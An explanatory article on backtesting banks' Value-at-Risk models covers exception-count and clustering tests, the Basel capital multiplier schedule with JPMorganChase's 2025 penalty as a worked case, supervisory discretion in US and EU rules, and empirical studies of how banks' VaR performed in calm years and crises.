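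| Pattern | N₀₀ | N₀₁ | N₁₀ | N₁₁ | Kupiec's statistic | Independence statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 25 days | 229 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| One month, in runs | 235 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 13.0 | 29.8 |
| One month, every other day | 229 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 13.0 | 0.8 |

All three banks are in the red zone and fail Kupiec's test by the same margin. The independence test also shows that the second bank's exceptions are clustered. Its exception rate is 60% the day after an exception and 1.7% after an ordinary day. But the test detects no clustering at the third bank, because none of its exceptions comes directly after another. The test therefore can't distinguish this bank from the one whose exceptions were spread evenly over the year.

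Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, addresses this weakness by checking whether any of the previous 5, 10 or 20 days had an exception. With five days, the third bank's statistic jumps to about 40. The evenly spaced pattern now also fails, with a statistic of about 4.7, because exceptions exactly 25 days apart are more regular than chance would make them. The tester must choose how many days to check, and Pajhede finds no clearly best number. The test misses slower clusters if the number is too small and uses up too much of the sample if it is too large.

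The independence test is most useful when the total number of exceptions looks acceptable. A bank with four exceptions in a year, all on successive days, is in the green zone and has a Kupiec statistic of 0.77, but its independence statistic is 23.5. Campbell argues that four exceptions in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread out evenly, although only the eight would raise the bank's capital requirement.

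Christoffersen also proposed a joint test of the exception rate and independence. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, writes its statistic as the sum of the statistics from the two separate tests, with a cut-off of 5.99. The bank with evenly spread exceptions scores about 14, and the bank whose exceptions come in runs scores about 43. The joint test can detect either fault, but when only one is present it is weaker than the test designed for that fault. Campbell simulates a 5% VaR that has the right coverage on average but a 20% chance of an exception after a previous one. With a year of data, the independence test detects this dependence 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

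The rule does not test for clustering, although the Basel Committee knew that exceptions can cluster when markets change abruptly. The Committee noted that ten exceptions after such a change might share one cause, and that the supervisor might then respond differently than to ten separate incidents. But it wanted supervisors to make this allowance only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

### How much the clustering tests can detect

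Lopez simulated 1,000 samples from a portfolio whose volatility rises after large moves and then subsides. He then checked how often Kupiec's test and the joint test rejected seven inaccurate VaR models, using cut-offs that wrongly reject 5% of accurate models. Four of the models show the range of results:

| VaR model | Kupiec's test rejects | Joint test rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant volatility, set too low | 52.3% | 56.3% |
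| Historical simulation with 500 days | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Volatility from a fast-moving average of recent results | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| True volatility, with tails that are too fat | 81.7% | 91.6% |

The fast-moving average does little harm because its volatility estimates are close to the true ones. Historical simulation is more worrying because banks use it widely and both tests fail to reject it about two-thirds of the time or more. The tests most often rejected the model with overly fat tails, but that model never had more exceptions than the true one. They rejected it for being too cautious, and the Basel rule would have kept such a model in the green zone.

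Christoffersen and Pelletier tried to get more from the same data by counting the days between exceptions. For an accurate 99% model, this gap averages 100 days, and the chance of an exception tomorrow doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. Clustering produces many short gaps and a few very long ones, so the chance is high just after an exception and then declines. Their best test fits a Weibull distribution to the gaps, which allows for this decline, and checks whether a constant chance would fit nearly as well.

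The researchers simulated five years of results for a bank that uses historical simulation to forecast a 5% VaR. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their test rejected the model 65.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for Christoffersen's original test. Their results for short samples and a 1% VaR are less reliable because they discarded simulated samples with fewer than two exceptions, and a real bank with one exception in two years can't discard its record.

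These tests work better on a 5% VaR than on a 1% VaR, mainly because a 5% VaR produces more exceptions. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) simulates the joint test over 572 days. With a 5% VaR, which gives about 29 exceptions on average, the test had 84% power against moderate clustering, where the chance of an exception was 24% right after another and 4% otherwise. With a 1% VaR, which gives only about six exceptions, the test had strong power only against severe clustering, where about half of all exceptions come right after another. Malecka (2021), in *Testing for a serial correlation*, describes Christoffersen's test as the industry standard but, citing several studies, calls its power unsatisfactory.

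### Longer windows and tests that never stop

More days would help. Campbell reports that two years of data raise the power of Kupiec's test against a 97% model from 65% to roughly 90%. The Basel boundary rules can also be applied to longer windows, still assuming independent days:

| Window | Yellow begins | Red begins | Accurate models outside green | 98% models in green | 97% models in green |
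| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 days | 5 | 10 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 500 days | 9 | 15 | 6.7% | 33.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 days | 15 | 24 | 8.2% | 10.3% | 0.1% |

With four years of data, the 97% model almost never stays in the green zone, but the 98% model still does in about one case in ten. Detecting subtler faults also takes long samples. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tested VaR figures calculated from a normal distribution against losses with larger extremes. In the most extreme case, the accurate 99% VaR was about 29% higher than the figure from the normal distribution, but the test needed 1,000 or 2,000 days of data to have a 70% chance of detecting the fault.

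A longer window delays the supervisor's reaction. Suppose a model has been accurate for years and its coverage then drops to 97%. Each further trading day adds an average of 0.02 exceptions to the count, because a day with a 3% chance of an exception replaces one with a 1% chance. With a 250-day window, the average count rises from 2.5 to the yellow boundary of five in 125 days. With 500 days, it takes 200 days to reach the boundary of nine, and with 1,000 days, it takes 250 days to reach 15. Quadrupling the window from 250 to 1,000 days thus doubles the delay from six months to a year.

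A long window also retains outdated exceptions. If a bank repairs its model after a month with many exceptions, they stay in a 1,000-day count for four years, even though they no longer describe the model in use. The bank may also have changed much of what it trades by then. The Basel Committee wanted as many observations as possible but also a regular test, so it chose a twelve-month window as a compromise.

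*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies tests that don't need a fixed window. A supervisor can check the results every day and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary test would produce too many false alarms, because even an accurate model will look bad on some day if the supervisor checks often enough. The newer tests work like a gambler who bets against the model at odds that would be fair if the model were accurate. If it is accurate, a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A supervisor who rejects the model only when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate model, however long the test runs.

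For VaR exceptions, one such bet uses the same ratios as the Bayesian example. The gambler's money triples on each exception and shrinks by about 2% on every other day. If the true chance of an exception is 1%, the gambler's expected gain is zero. Starting with $1, the gambler passes $20 after three exceptions if they all come within 17 trading days. If the betting starts with the first exception, the bank with an exception every other day reaches that point on the fifth day of its bad month. If the exceptions come every 25 days, starting on day 13, the gambler passes $20 at the fifth exception, on day 113.

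If the gambler had started 125 days earlier and seen no exceptions in that time, only about 8 cents would be left, and it would take six exceptions in quick succession to reach $20. A bank's exception-free days in calm markets could therefore delay detection later. Oestmann and Dickhaus examine different ways of setting the bets and the number of days needed to catch a given error. They apply the method to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Wang and Yu (2026) do the same in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, and their simulations include a bank that first overstates its risk and later understates it.

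Daily checking helps detect a sudden cluster of exceptions, but it helps much less with a slow, steady error. Against a model with 97% coverage, the gambler's money grows by an average of about 1.3% a day on a logarithmic scale. Turning $1 into $20 therefore takes around 230 trading days, nearly as long as the year the Basel rule uses.

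## How the count raises a bank's capital requirement

A bank's exception count sets its multiplier, the number by which the bank must multiply its own VaR to get its required capital. Under the 1996 rules, the multiplier is 3.00 in the green zone and 4.00 in the red zone. A bank in the red zone must therefore hold a third more capital than a bank in the green zone with the same VaR.

### The capital formula

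The bank calculates two figures from its ten-day 99% VaR and must hold capital equal to the higher one:

VaR capital = the higher of (latest VaR) and (m × average VaR over the past 60 trading days)

Here m is the multiplier. The example bank has a ten-day VaR of about $7.6 million. If its VaR has also averaged that much over the past 60 days, the bank needs $22.8 million of capital with a multiplier of 3.00, $25.8 million after five exceptions and $30.4 million after ten. The latest VaR matters only if it exceeds three times the average. Supervisors intended the factor of three to allow for what models tend to miss, such as extreme price moves and markets that stop behaving as they did in the past.

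After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors added a second charge based on stressed VaR. The bank takes its current positions and calculates VaR with data from a past year of severe market stress. JPMorganChase does this at least once a week and averages the results over 12 weeks, but the formula and its multiplier are otherwise the same as for the first charge. The multiplier applies even though nobody backtests stressed VaR. Stressed VaR estimates what today's positions might lose if a past crisis came back, so results from an ordinary trading day can't show whether the estimate is right.

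Applying the same multiplier to the VaR and stressed VaR charges makes sense if both figures have the same fault. For example, a model that omits a risk factor will probably understate losses in both calm and stressed markets. But exceptions caused by a sudden rise in volatility are weak evidence against stressed VaR, which already assumes a crisis, and they still raise the stressed VaR charge.

Banks convert the capital required for market risk into risk-weighted assets, the exposure total used as the denominator of capital ratios, so they can combine it with their other risks. They multiply the required capital by 12.5 because the basic minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets and 1 / 0.08 is 12.5.

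### The 1996 schedule and the current one

The current Basel rules start from a multiplier of 1.50 instead of 3.00. The two schedules from the Basel Committee look very different but raise capital by nearly the same percentages:

| Exceptions in 250 days | 1996 multiplier | Increase | Current multiplier | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | 3.00 | – | 1.50 | – |
| 5 | 3.40 | 13.3% | 1.70 | 13.3% |
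| 6 | 3.50 | 16.7% | 1.76 | 17.3% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 21.7% | 1.83 | 22.0% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 25.0% | 1.88 | 25.3% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 28.3% | 1.92 | 28.0% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 33.3% | 2.00 | 33.3% |

The current multiplier applies to a different risk figure, expected shortfall in a period of stress, so its lower starting point doesn't mean that banks need half as much capital. The count of exceptions still comes from one-day 99% VaR. The Basel Committee also lets supervisors raise the multiplier above 1.50 for a bank that falls short of the qualitative standards for risk management, even if its backtest is clean.

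With the multiplier halved, a sharp rise in a bank's measured risk can more easily remove the penalty for exceptions for a time. The bank still needs capital equal to the higher of its latest risk figure and the average times the multiplier, but the latest figure now sets the requirement once it exceeds only about 1.5 times the average, instead of three times. The multiplier doesn't apply to the latest figure, so if that figure jumps to 1.8 times the average, a bank with no exceptions and a bank with six need roughly the same capital.

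### Why five exceptions add 0.40

The Basel Committee wanted each increase in the multiplier to be large enough to bring the model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days is 2%, which implies 98% coverage. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 98% loss is 2.05 standard deviations and the 99% loss is 2.33. Their ratio is 1.133, which the Committee rounds to about 1.14, so the bank's VaR is too low by that factor. Multiplying 3 by 1.133 gives a new multiplier of 3.40.

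The Committee worked through only this case, but the same calculation can be done for the other counts. It can also be repeated for a distribution with fat tails, in which extreme results are more common than in a normal distribution. The table uses Student's t with four degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for market returns:

| Exceptions | Implied coverage | Multiplier needed, normal distribution | Multiplier needed, fat tails | 1996 schedule |
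| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 98.0% | 3.40 | 3.75 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 97.6% | 3.53 | 3.99 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 97.2% | 3.65 | 4.22 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 96.8% | 3.77 | 4.43 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 96.4% | 3.88 | 4.63 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 96.0% | 3.99 | 4.82 | 4.00 |

The schedule's increases are never more than 0.03 away from those calculated with a normal distribution. This is a little odd, because the Committee warned that fat tails may call for larger increases and described them as an important factor in its choice of numbers. With tails as fat as those in the table, a bank with ten exceptions would need an increase of 1.82, but the schedule's increase is only 1.00.

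The calculation also treats the observed exception rate as the model's true rate. A bank whose accurate model has five exceptions by bad luck still faces a 13% higher capital requirement.

The green zone departs from the Committee's logic. Four exceptions imply 98.4% coverage, which on the same calculation would call for a multiplier of 3.25, but the rule adds nothing to the base multiplier. The fifth exception adds 0.40. The sixth through tenth each add only 0.10 or 0.15, and the eleventh adds nothing.

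The multiplier stops at 4.00, so it can make up for only limited understatement of VaR. A bank that reports three-quarters of its true VaR and ends up in the red zone needs capital of 0.75 × 4 = 3 times its true VaR, the same as an honest bank in the green zone. A bank that reports half its true VaR needs only twice its true VaR, a third less than the honest bank, even with the maximum penalty. For understatements that large, the supervisor has to rely on other powers, above all withdrawing the model.

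### JPMorganChase's penalty in 2025

JPMorganChase recently moved into the yellow zone and out again. It had two exceptions in the last quarter of 2024 and two more in the first quarter of 2025, according to the article *JP Morgan’s VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1* on the trade site Risk.net. The four losses were 108%, 262%, 154% and 115% of VaR. The multiplier was still at its minimum.

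The bank then had another two exceptions in the second quarter of 2025, making six in nine months, and its multiplier went straight from 3.0 to 3.5. *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*, also on Risk.net, reports that the multiplier was above the minimum for the first time since the third quarter of 2022, and that the bank's market risk-weighted assets rose by $4.1 billion.

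The bank's own figures give the same sum. At the end of June 2025, JPMorganChase reported required capital of $740 million for VaR and $1,543 million for stressed VaR, or $2,283 million in total. With a multiplier of 3.0 instead of 3.5, the total would have been $1,957 million. The difference of $326 million, multiplied by 12.5, is $4.1 billion. About two-thirds of the difference comes from stressed VaR, which nobody backtests.

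The count does not reflect the size of a bank's losses. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* puts JPMorganChase's two losses in the second quarter at $188 million combined. Goldman Sachs lost more on its two exceptions that quarter, $295 million, but JPMorganChase got the higher multiplier because it already had four exceptions. Among those four, a loss of 262% of VaR counted the same as a loss of 108%. If the VaR had been accurate and daily results followed a normal distribution, a loss of 262% of VaR would occur less than once in a million years.

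JPMorganChase reported that its multiplier was still 3.5 at the end of September 2025 and back at 3.0 by the end of December. By then the two exceptions from late 2024 had left the 250-day window. Its reports for those two quarters also mention two exceptions each, which is hard to reconcile with the multipliers, so adding the quarterly figures together would be a mistake. JPMorganChase (2026) gives 3.0 again for the end of March, and the multiplier was the same on 30 June.

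In the June 2026 figures, JPMorganChase's multiplier was 3.0, and its capital requirement was $628 million for VaR and $1,377 million for stressed VaR, or $2,005 million in total. If the multiplier returned to 3.5, this total would rise by a sixth, or $334 million, which would add about $4.2 billion to risk-weighted assets.

The increase would be small for a bank of this size, at 0.2% of its $2,124 billion in risk-weighted assets under the same rules. The ratio of its common equity, the best-quality capital, to risk-weighted assets would fall from 14.25% to 14.22%. Its required ratio was 11.5%, so the amount of common equity it must hold would rise by about $480 million. It had $303 billion.

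One reason is that the multiplier affects only part of the market-risk requirement. The two VaR charges made up $2,005 million of the $8,904 million total. The largest part, $5,716 million, was for issuer-specific risks that the bank's approved models don't cover. The bank calculates that part using weights prescribed by supervisors. Raising the multiplier by a sixth would therefore raise total market-risk capital by less than 4%.

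Ordinary changes in VaR can outweigh the penalty. Between June and September 2025, the bank's average ten-day VaR fell from $211 million to $162 million, so its capital for VaR fell from $740 million to $567 million, although the multiplier stayed at 3.5. The September figure was less than the $628 million the bank needed in June 2026 without any penalty.

JPMorganChase was closer to the red zone in an earlier quarter, when one new exception raised its multiplier to 3.85, the level for nine exceptions (*JP Morgan's VAR multiplier increases following Q2 breach*). Citi also had an exception that quarter, but its VaR-based capital requirement stayed flat.

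### Who has to prove what

Global Trading attributed the 2025 increase to the Federal Reserve, which it said had lost patience with the bank and "started cracking down". People familiar with the bank told the site that regulations set the increase in advance, based on the number of exceptions.

The US rule supports the second account. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a bank must count its exceptions once a quarter, look up the multiplier in a table and apply it to both VaR and stressed VaR until the next quarter's results. No official has to decide on an increase, but one can override the table by notifying the bank in writing that a different adjustment or other action is appropriate.

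The Basel Committee left somewhat more room for judgement in 1996. It didn't want increases in the yellow zone to be "purely automatic", and it didn't want to punish banks for bad luck. But it told supervisors to presume that an increase was warranted unless the bank could demonstrate that its model was fundamentally sound.

A count of five or six exceptions can't prove that a model is inaccurate, so if the supervisor had to prove it, most banks in the yellow zone would probably never face a higher capital requirement. The bank is also better placed to find out what went wrong, since it has the positions, the code and the daily results. It must document and explain every exception. It can also offer tests at other confidence levels, or evidence on the size of its losses. The Committee considered losses far above VaR more worrying than losses just over it, so the 262% loss could matter more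 at this stage than the 108% one.

In the red zone, the supervisor should automatically raise the multiplier from three to four, investigate the cause and require the bank to start improving its model immediately. In the rare case where one abrupt market change caused all the exceptions, the supervisor might instead tell the bank to update its model as quickly as it can do so soundly.

The Basel Committee's current text is firmer about the middle zone, now called amber. There, the supervisor "will impose" a higher capital requirement, and the number of exceptions generally guides the size of the increase. In the red zone, the supervisor will automatically increase the multiplier or may disallow the model.

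### Four groups of causes

To judge a bank's defence, the supervisor needs to know why the exceptions happened. The Basel Committee sorted the possible causes into four groups in 1996 and suggested a response to each:

| Cause | Examples | Suggested response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic integrity of the model | Systems that miss the risk of some positions; miscalculated volatilities or correlations | Raise the multiplier and have the model reviewed; in severe cases, consider disallowing it |
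| Insufficient precision | Too few maturity groups; an omitted spread | Raise the multiplier if the bank's model is more prone to this than others |
| Bad luck or unexpected markets | Chance; higher volatility than expected; prices that stop moving together as before | Accept that every model has some of these |
| Intraday trading | A large, loss-making change in positions after the VaR calculation | Consider raising the multiplier |

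The examples of insufficient precision are ordinary simplifications. A bank might group all bonds that mature in five to ten years and assume that their yields move together. With too few groups, its VaR will leave out losses that occur when six-year and nine-year yields move apart. It might also model government bond yields but leave out the spread, the extra yield that companies pay on their bonds, and then lose money when the spread widens. No model avoids all such approximations, so the Committee asked supervisors to compare the bank with other banks.

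A serious cause can produce fewer exceptions than a minor one. One of the Committee's examples of an integrity problem is a computer that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225. If the bank makes this error when averaging its squared price moves, its volatility estimate and VaR will be about 5% too low. With normally distributed results, the model would average 3.4 exceptions a year instead of 2.5. The bank would usually stay in the green zone, where the count gives the supervisor no reason to look for the error.

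Unexpected market moves are the easiest defence for a bank to offer, because most of its exceptions occur in turbulent periods. The bankers in Global Trading's article used this defence in 2025, arguing that exceptions were unavoidable after the US tariffs of 2 April caused weeks of extreme volatility. Their argument had some support, since Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also had exceptions in the second quarter, and exceptions at several banks at once suggest a shared cause. But four of JPMorganChase's six exceptions came before that quarter began, so the April tariffs could explain two at most.

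It is also hard to separate unexpected markets from insufficient precision. A bank whose model reacts slowly can truthfully attribute its exceptions to a jump in volatility, but its supervisor can also be right that a faster model would have had fewer. The Committee's guidance is that an increase is appropriate when the problem is correctable, as opposed to an unexpected bout of volatility "which nearly all models may fail to predict".

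### Supervisory discretion in US and EU law

The US and the EU both turned the 1996 schedule into law, but they give supervisors different ways to depart from it. In the US, the regulator can set a different adjustment by written notice for any reason it finds appropriate, and that adjustment could in principle be higher or lower than the one in the schedule.

Article 366 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets the multipliers for VaR and stressed VaR at a minimum of 3, plus an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on the number of exceptions.

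The European Banking Authority notes in *Reported overshootings in C 24.00* that the same article lets supervisors base the addition on hypothetical P&L alone, instead of on the larger of the two counts. A bank with six exceptions on actual P&L and three on hypothetical P&L could then have a multiplier of 3.00 instead of 3.50. In effect, the supervisor can disregard exceptions caused by intraday trading, the fourth of the Committee's groups. EU legislators also added a temporary article that let supervisors exclude exceptions caused by pandemic market turmoil in 2020 and 2021 if the model was not at fault. Better Regulation reproduces that article in *Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020).

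US regulators also have powers beyond raising the multiplier. *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk*, the version of the rule for national banks in the eCFR, lets their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, rescind its approval of all or part of a model that no longer complies with the rule or fails to reflect the bank's risks accurately. The regulator doesn't need a particular number of exceptions to do this, and it then determines an appropriate capital requirement itself. It can also leave the model in place and require more capital than the formula gives, after notifying the bank and letting it respond.

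Losing permission to use its own model can raise a bank's capital requirement far more than a higher multiplier would, because the bank may lose the credit for diversification that the model gives. Under the current Basel rules, a single trading desk can lose this permission while the rest of the bank keeps its model.

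## What banks' records show in calm years and in crises

Supervisors raise a bank's multiplier when it has so many exceptions that its VaR is probably too low. But for much of the time since 1998, large banks' VaR has been too high in calm markets, sometimes several times too high, and some banks have gone years without an exception. In turbulent markets, some of the same banks have had more exceptions in a few weeks than an accurate model should produce in a year.

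### Six US banks in 1998

Banks rarely let outsiders see their daily trading results. Berkowitz and O’Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained them for six large US banks, along with each day's 99% VaR. Most of the records run from January 1998 to March 2000. To keep the banks anonymous, the researchers divided each bank's figures by the standard deviation of its daily results:

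| Bank | Days | Expected exceptions | Actual exceptions | Of these, August–October 1998 | Average VaR | Loss exceeded on 1% of days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 569 | 5.7 | 3 | 3 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 581 | 5.8 | 6 | 5 | 1.74 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 585 | 5.9 | 3 | 3 | 4.41 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 573 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 5.22 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 746 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 5.62 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 586 | 5.9 | 3 | 2 | 1.72 | 0.97 |
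| Total | 3,640 | 36.4 | 16 | 14 | | |

The last two columns should be close, and they roughly are at Banks 1 and 2. Bank 4's average VaR was more than three times the loss it was meant to forecast.

Of the six banks' 16 exceptions, 14 came between August and October 1998, when Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its debt, and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. About four would have been normal for those three months. The banks had two exceptions in the rest of the period, when about 33 would have been normal.

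Even so, only Bank 2 had enough exceptions to leave the green zone. Bank 6 stayed in the green zone with three losses that exceeded VaR by an average of 5.8 standard deviations. Its VaR averaged 1.7 standard deviations, so these losses were more than four times its typical forecast.

The banks' daily results were only weakly correlated with one another, even during the crisis. Most pairs of banks had correlations below 0.2, though the correlations roughly doubled when Berkowitz and O'Brien compared five-day results. They suggest that a crisis may reach different markets on different days, and that banks have some choice about when to record gains and losses on rarely traded positions. The same crisis can therefore cause exceptions at several banks on different days.

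### Why VaR was too high in calm markets

The average exception rate was below 1% partly because the six banks' results included fees, which their VaR did not allow for. The banks didn't report fees separately, so the researchers made a rough correction by subtracting each bank's average daily result from every day's result. This raised the average exception rate to about 1%, but it barely changed the rates at Banks 3, 4 and 5, which had the highest VaR. It also added more exceptions to the months that already had most of them.

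Several of the banks with the highest VaR calculated separate figures for groups of positions, such as currencies and interest rates, and added them up, as the regulations required of banks that combined separate figures. This overstates the total because it ignores diversification between the groups. Banks 3, 4 and 5 also had less experience with risk models and generally used less sophisticated ones. Berkowitz and O'Brien thought that such banks might leave themselves more room for error, since the rule penalises banks for having too many exceptions but not for having too few.

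In *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, presented at a central bankers' conference in June 2001, Simone Manganelli of the European Central Bank answered the title's question with "very inaccurate!" Manganelli argued that excessive VaR affects competition, since banks with poor risk systems are in effect penalized through higher capital, and considered the supervisors' one-sided penalty one of the causes of excessive VaR.

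### A simple model as a benchmark

The six banks' models tracked tens of thousands of positions and several thousand market prices. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared them with a model that used none of this information. Their GARCH model (short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) forecasts a bank's next result from its past results alone, and updates its estimate of volatility every day:

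tomorrow's variance = a + b × (today's variance) + c × (today's surprise)²

The surprise is the difference between the day's result and the forecast average, and the model estimates a, b and c from past results. Suppose a is 0.02, b is 0.90, c is 0.08 and the standard deviation is currently 1. A surprise loss of five standard deviations then raises the variance to 0.02 + 0.90 + 0.08 × 25 = 2.92. The standard deviation rises to 1.71, and VaR rises by about 71% overnight. In historical simulation with 250 days of data, the same loss moves the cut-off up by only one place in the ranking.

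The GARCH model produced 43 exceptions in the 3,640 days, or 1.2%, and its average VaR was lower than the bank's own at five of the six banks. At four of the five banks with exceptions in the crisis, the GARCH VaR would have risen by 80% to 250% from its level in the previous three months. The banks' own VaR figures changed by between −20% and +30%.

The simple model didn't eliminate the cluster, however. It had 20 exceptions between August and October 1998, six more than the banks' models, although losses exceeded VaR by about the same total amount. It also had an unfair advantage over the first 165 days, because the researchers fitted it to those days before using it to "forecast" them. For most banks, the true forecasts began only in the third week of August 1998.

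A later test was much less favourable to GARCH. In *Challenges with VaR models in a turbulent market*, the consultancy Zanders applied several models to a portfolio of US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds between January 2021 and January 2023. The GARCH model was in the red zone on 32% of test dates, mainly because its VaR fell too low in calm markets. Historical simulation did better but also reached the red zone at times. Zanders was promoting a third method, so its choice of portfolio and period calls for some caution. Still, when a model's VaR falls quickly in calm markets, losses in the next shock are more likely to exceed it.

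### Canadian banks before and during the financial crisis

The record of Canada's six largest banks was even more lopsided. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, compared with an expected 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%, and attributed this to extreme caution and to underestimating diversification when adding up VaR figures.

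Neither the banks nor the regulator would supply the data, so Wang and Deng wrote software to read the daily figures off the graphs in the banks' annual reports. They describe the method in an earlier student project, *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (2006). In the project's data, Bank of Montreal lost money on only 28 of 1,268 days. The bank could have cut its VaR by 80% and still had ten exceptions, fewer than the nearly 13 an accurate model would average.

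According to the project, Bank of Montreal reported hypothetical P&L, which assumes fixed positions. That is hard to believe, because fixed positions should lose money on about half of all days, and the bank had only five or six losing days a year. The published results probably included a good deal of customer income, which may explain part of the VaR model's apparent caution.

Another student project, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks* (Chen and Zheng, 2010), used the same kind of data for five of these banks during the financial crisis. Together, the banks had 47 exceptions in 4,340 trading days, close to the expected 43. Bank of Montreal had 26 of them and Royal Bank of Canada 16, while Scotiabank and Toronto-Dominion had one each. The total was close to what five accurate models would produce only because two banks had far too many exceptions and the other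 three had too few.

### US banks before, during and after the crisis

The Federal Reserve Board economists O’Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, had confidential daily records from five large US banks. These began in the early 2000s for most of the banks and continued through the financial crisis, which the researchers dated from June 2007. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. Splitting the sample gives a very different picture:

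| | Before June 2007 | Crisis, three better banks | Crisis, two worse banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of days with an exception | Close to zero at most banks | 2.7% to 4% | 5% and 10% |
| Average VaR compared with the loss exceeded on 1% of days | About twice as large | 40% to 70% as large | At most 30% as large |

An exception rate of 2.7% means about seven exceptions a year, and a rate of 10% means 25. None of the five banks could have stayed in the green zone for long at its crisis rate. All five also failed the independence test over the full period.

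The average is similar in Begley and colleagues' data, where 15 large global banks had 0.62 exceptions each per quarter between 2002 and 2012. That is 2.5 a year, which is what accurate 99% models should produce. But the period includes the calm years and the crisis, so the average is weak evidence of how well the models worked in either.

O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' VaR moved too slowly. At least 75% of the variation in the size of daily gains and losses came from cycles shorter than three months, while most of the variation in VaR came from longer cycles. In the crisis, results became much more volatile in 2007, but average VaR rose only gradually until late 2008.

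Long samples explain much of the delay. The banks used between one and five years of past data, about three on average, and their data were typically a month out of date. In historical simulation, a bank with five years of data (about 1,250 days) reports roughly the 13th-worst result as its VaR. If markets become so volatile that bad days are worse than any already in the sample, VaR doesn't depend entirely on the new conditions until 13 such days have entered the sample, compared with three for a bank using one year of data.

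GARCH models again did better on average. Their exception rate was 0.9% before the crisis. During the crisis they still had too many exceptions, but these showed little clustering. Historical simulation, applied to two years of each bank's own results, had an exception rate of 1.4% before the crisis, but during the crisis its exceptions were both too frequent and clustered.

Even a VaR that is too high can be useful if it rises before results become more volatile. Before the crisis, VaR at most of the banks predicted the size of the next day's gain or loss to some extent, often better than the GARCH model. During the crisis, it still did so at the three better banks but not at the other two. Perignon and Smith (2010) had found no such predictive power in the daily VaR published by five large banks, most of them Canadian or European, for 2001–2004. Several earlier studies of US banks, however,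 found that VaR predicted how volatile results would be over the next quarter.

In the later version of their study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), O'Brien and Szerszeń added the years after the crisis and found that VaR was too high again. Slow adjustment probably contributed here too, since the worst days of autumn 2008 would have stayed in a five-year sample until late 2013. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, a separate study of seven banks from 2001 to 2014 by Tran, Gilder and Joseph, also found that banks tended to overstate VaR.

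### UBS and other banks in 2007 and 2008

The Swiss bank UBS reported 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. An accurate 99% model has about a one-in-a-billion chance of going that long without an exception, and it would average fewer than one exception a quarter. UBS had enough exceptions in those three months for the red zone. Credit Suisse reported seven that quarter, after two in the first half of the year.

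The same article lists three American investment banks that reported VaR at the 95% level, where about three exceptions a quarter are normal. Bear Stearns had ten, Goldman Sachs five and Lehman Brothers three. Lehman's count was normal, though the article presents all three counts as signs of trouble. Lehman's lack of exceptions in the first half of the year is more suspicious, because about six would have been normal.

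UBS fared worse a year later, with 25 exceptions in the last quarter of 2008, or more than one every three trading days (UBS 2009). Its backtest excluded fees and intraday trading, so neither could account for the exceptions. UBS calculated VaR from five years of data, most of it from the calm period before the crisis.

In the first quarter of 2009, the number fell to two. UBS credited improvements to its model and newer data that included the volatility of late 2008. But its average one-day VaR fell from 141 million to 133 million Swiss francs, so its daily losses must have shrunk too. UBS was reducing its risky positions at the time, which would have lowered both.

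### Exceptions since 2020

The next large cluster came in March 2020, when several banks had multiple exceptions as markets reacted to the spread of COVID-19. US banks then had no more than seven exceptions in total in any quarter from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, according to Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*. From late 2021 to early 2023, as inflation and interest rates rose and Russia invaded Ukraine, the quarterly total ranged from 10 to 30. It was back up to 15 in the last quarter of 2024.

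If the roughly 35 banks covered by the article all had accurate models, they should have had around 22 exceptions between them every quarter. By that standard, seven is very low, 15 is still low, and the peak of 30 in the second quarter of 2022 is only about a third too high. The article nevertheless describes these years as the toughest test yet for banks' models.

Exceptions at that peak were more concentrated in particular banks than chance would suggest. If 35 banks had accurate models and exceptions occurred independently from day to day, about 16 banks would have at least one exception in a quarter, averaging 1.3 each. In the second quarter of 2022, 14 banks had exceptions, averaging 2.1 each. In the last quarter of 2024, 12 banks had exceptions, averaging 1.25 each, which is much closer to what chance would produce.

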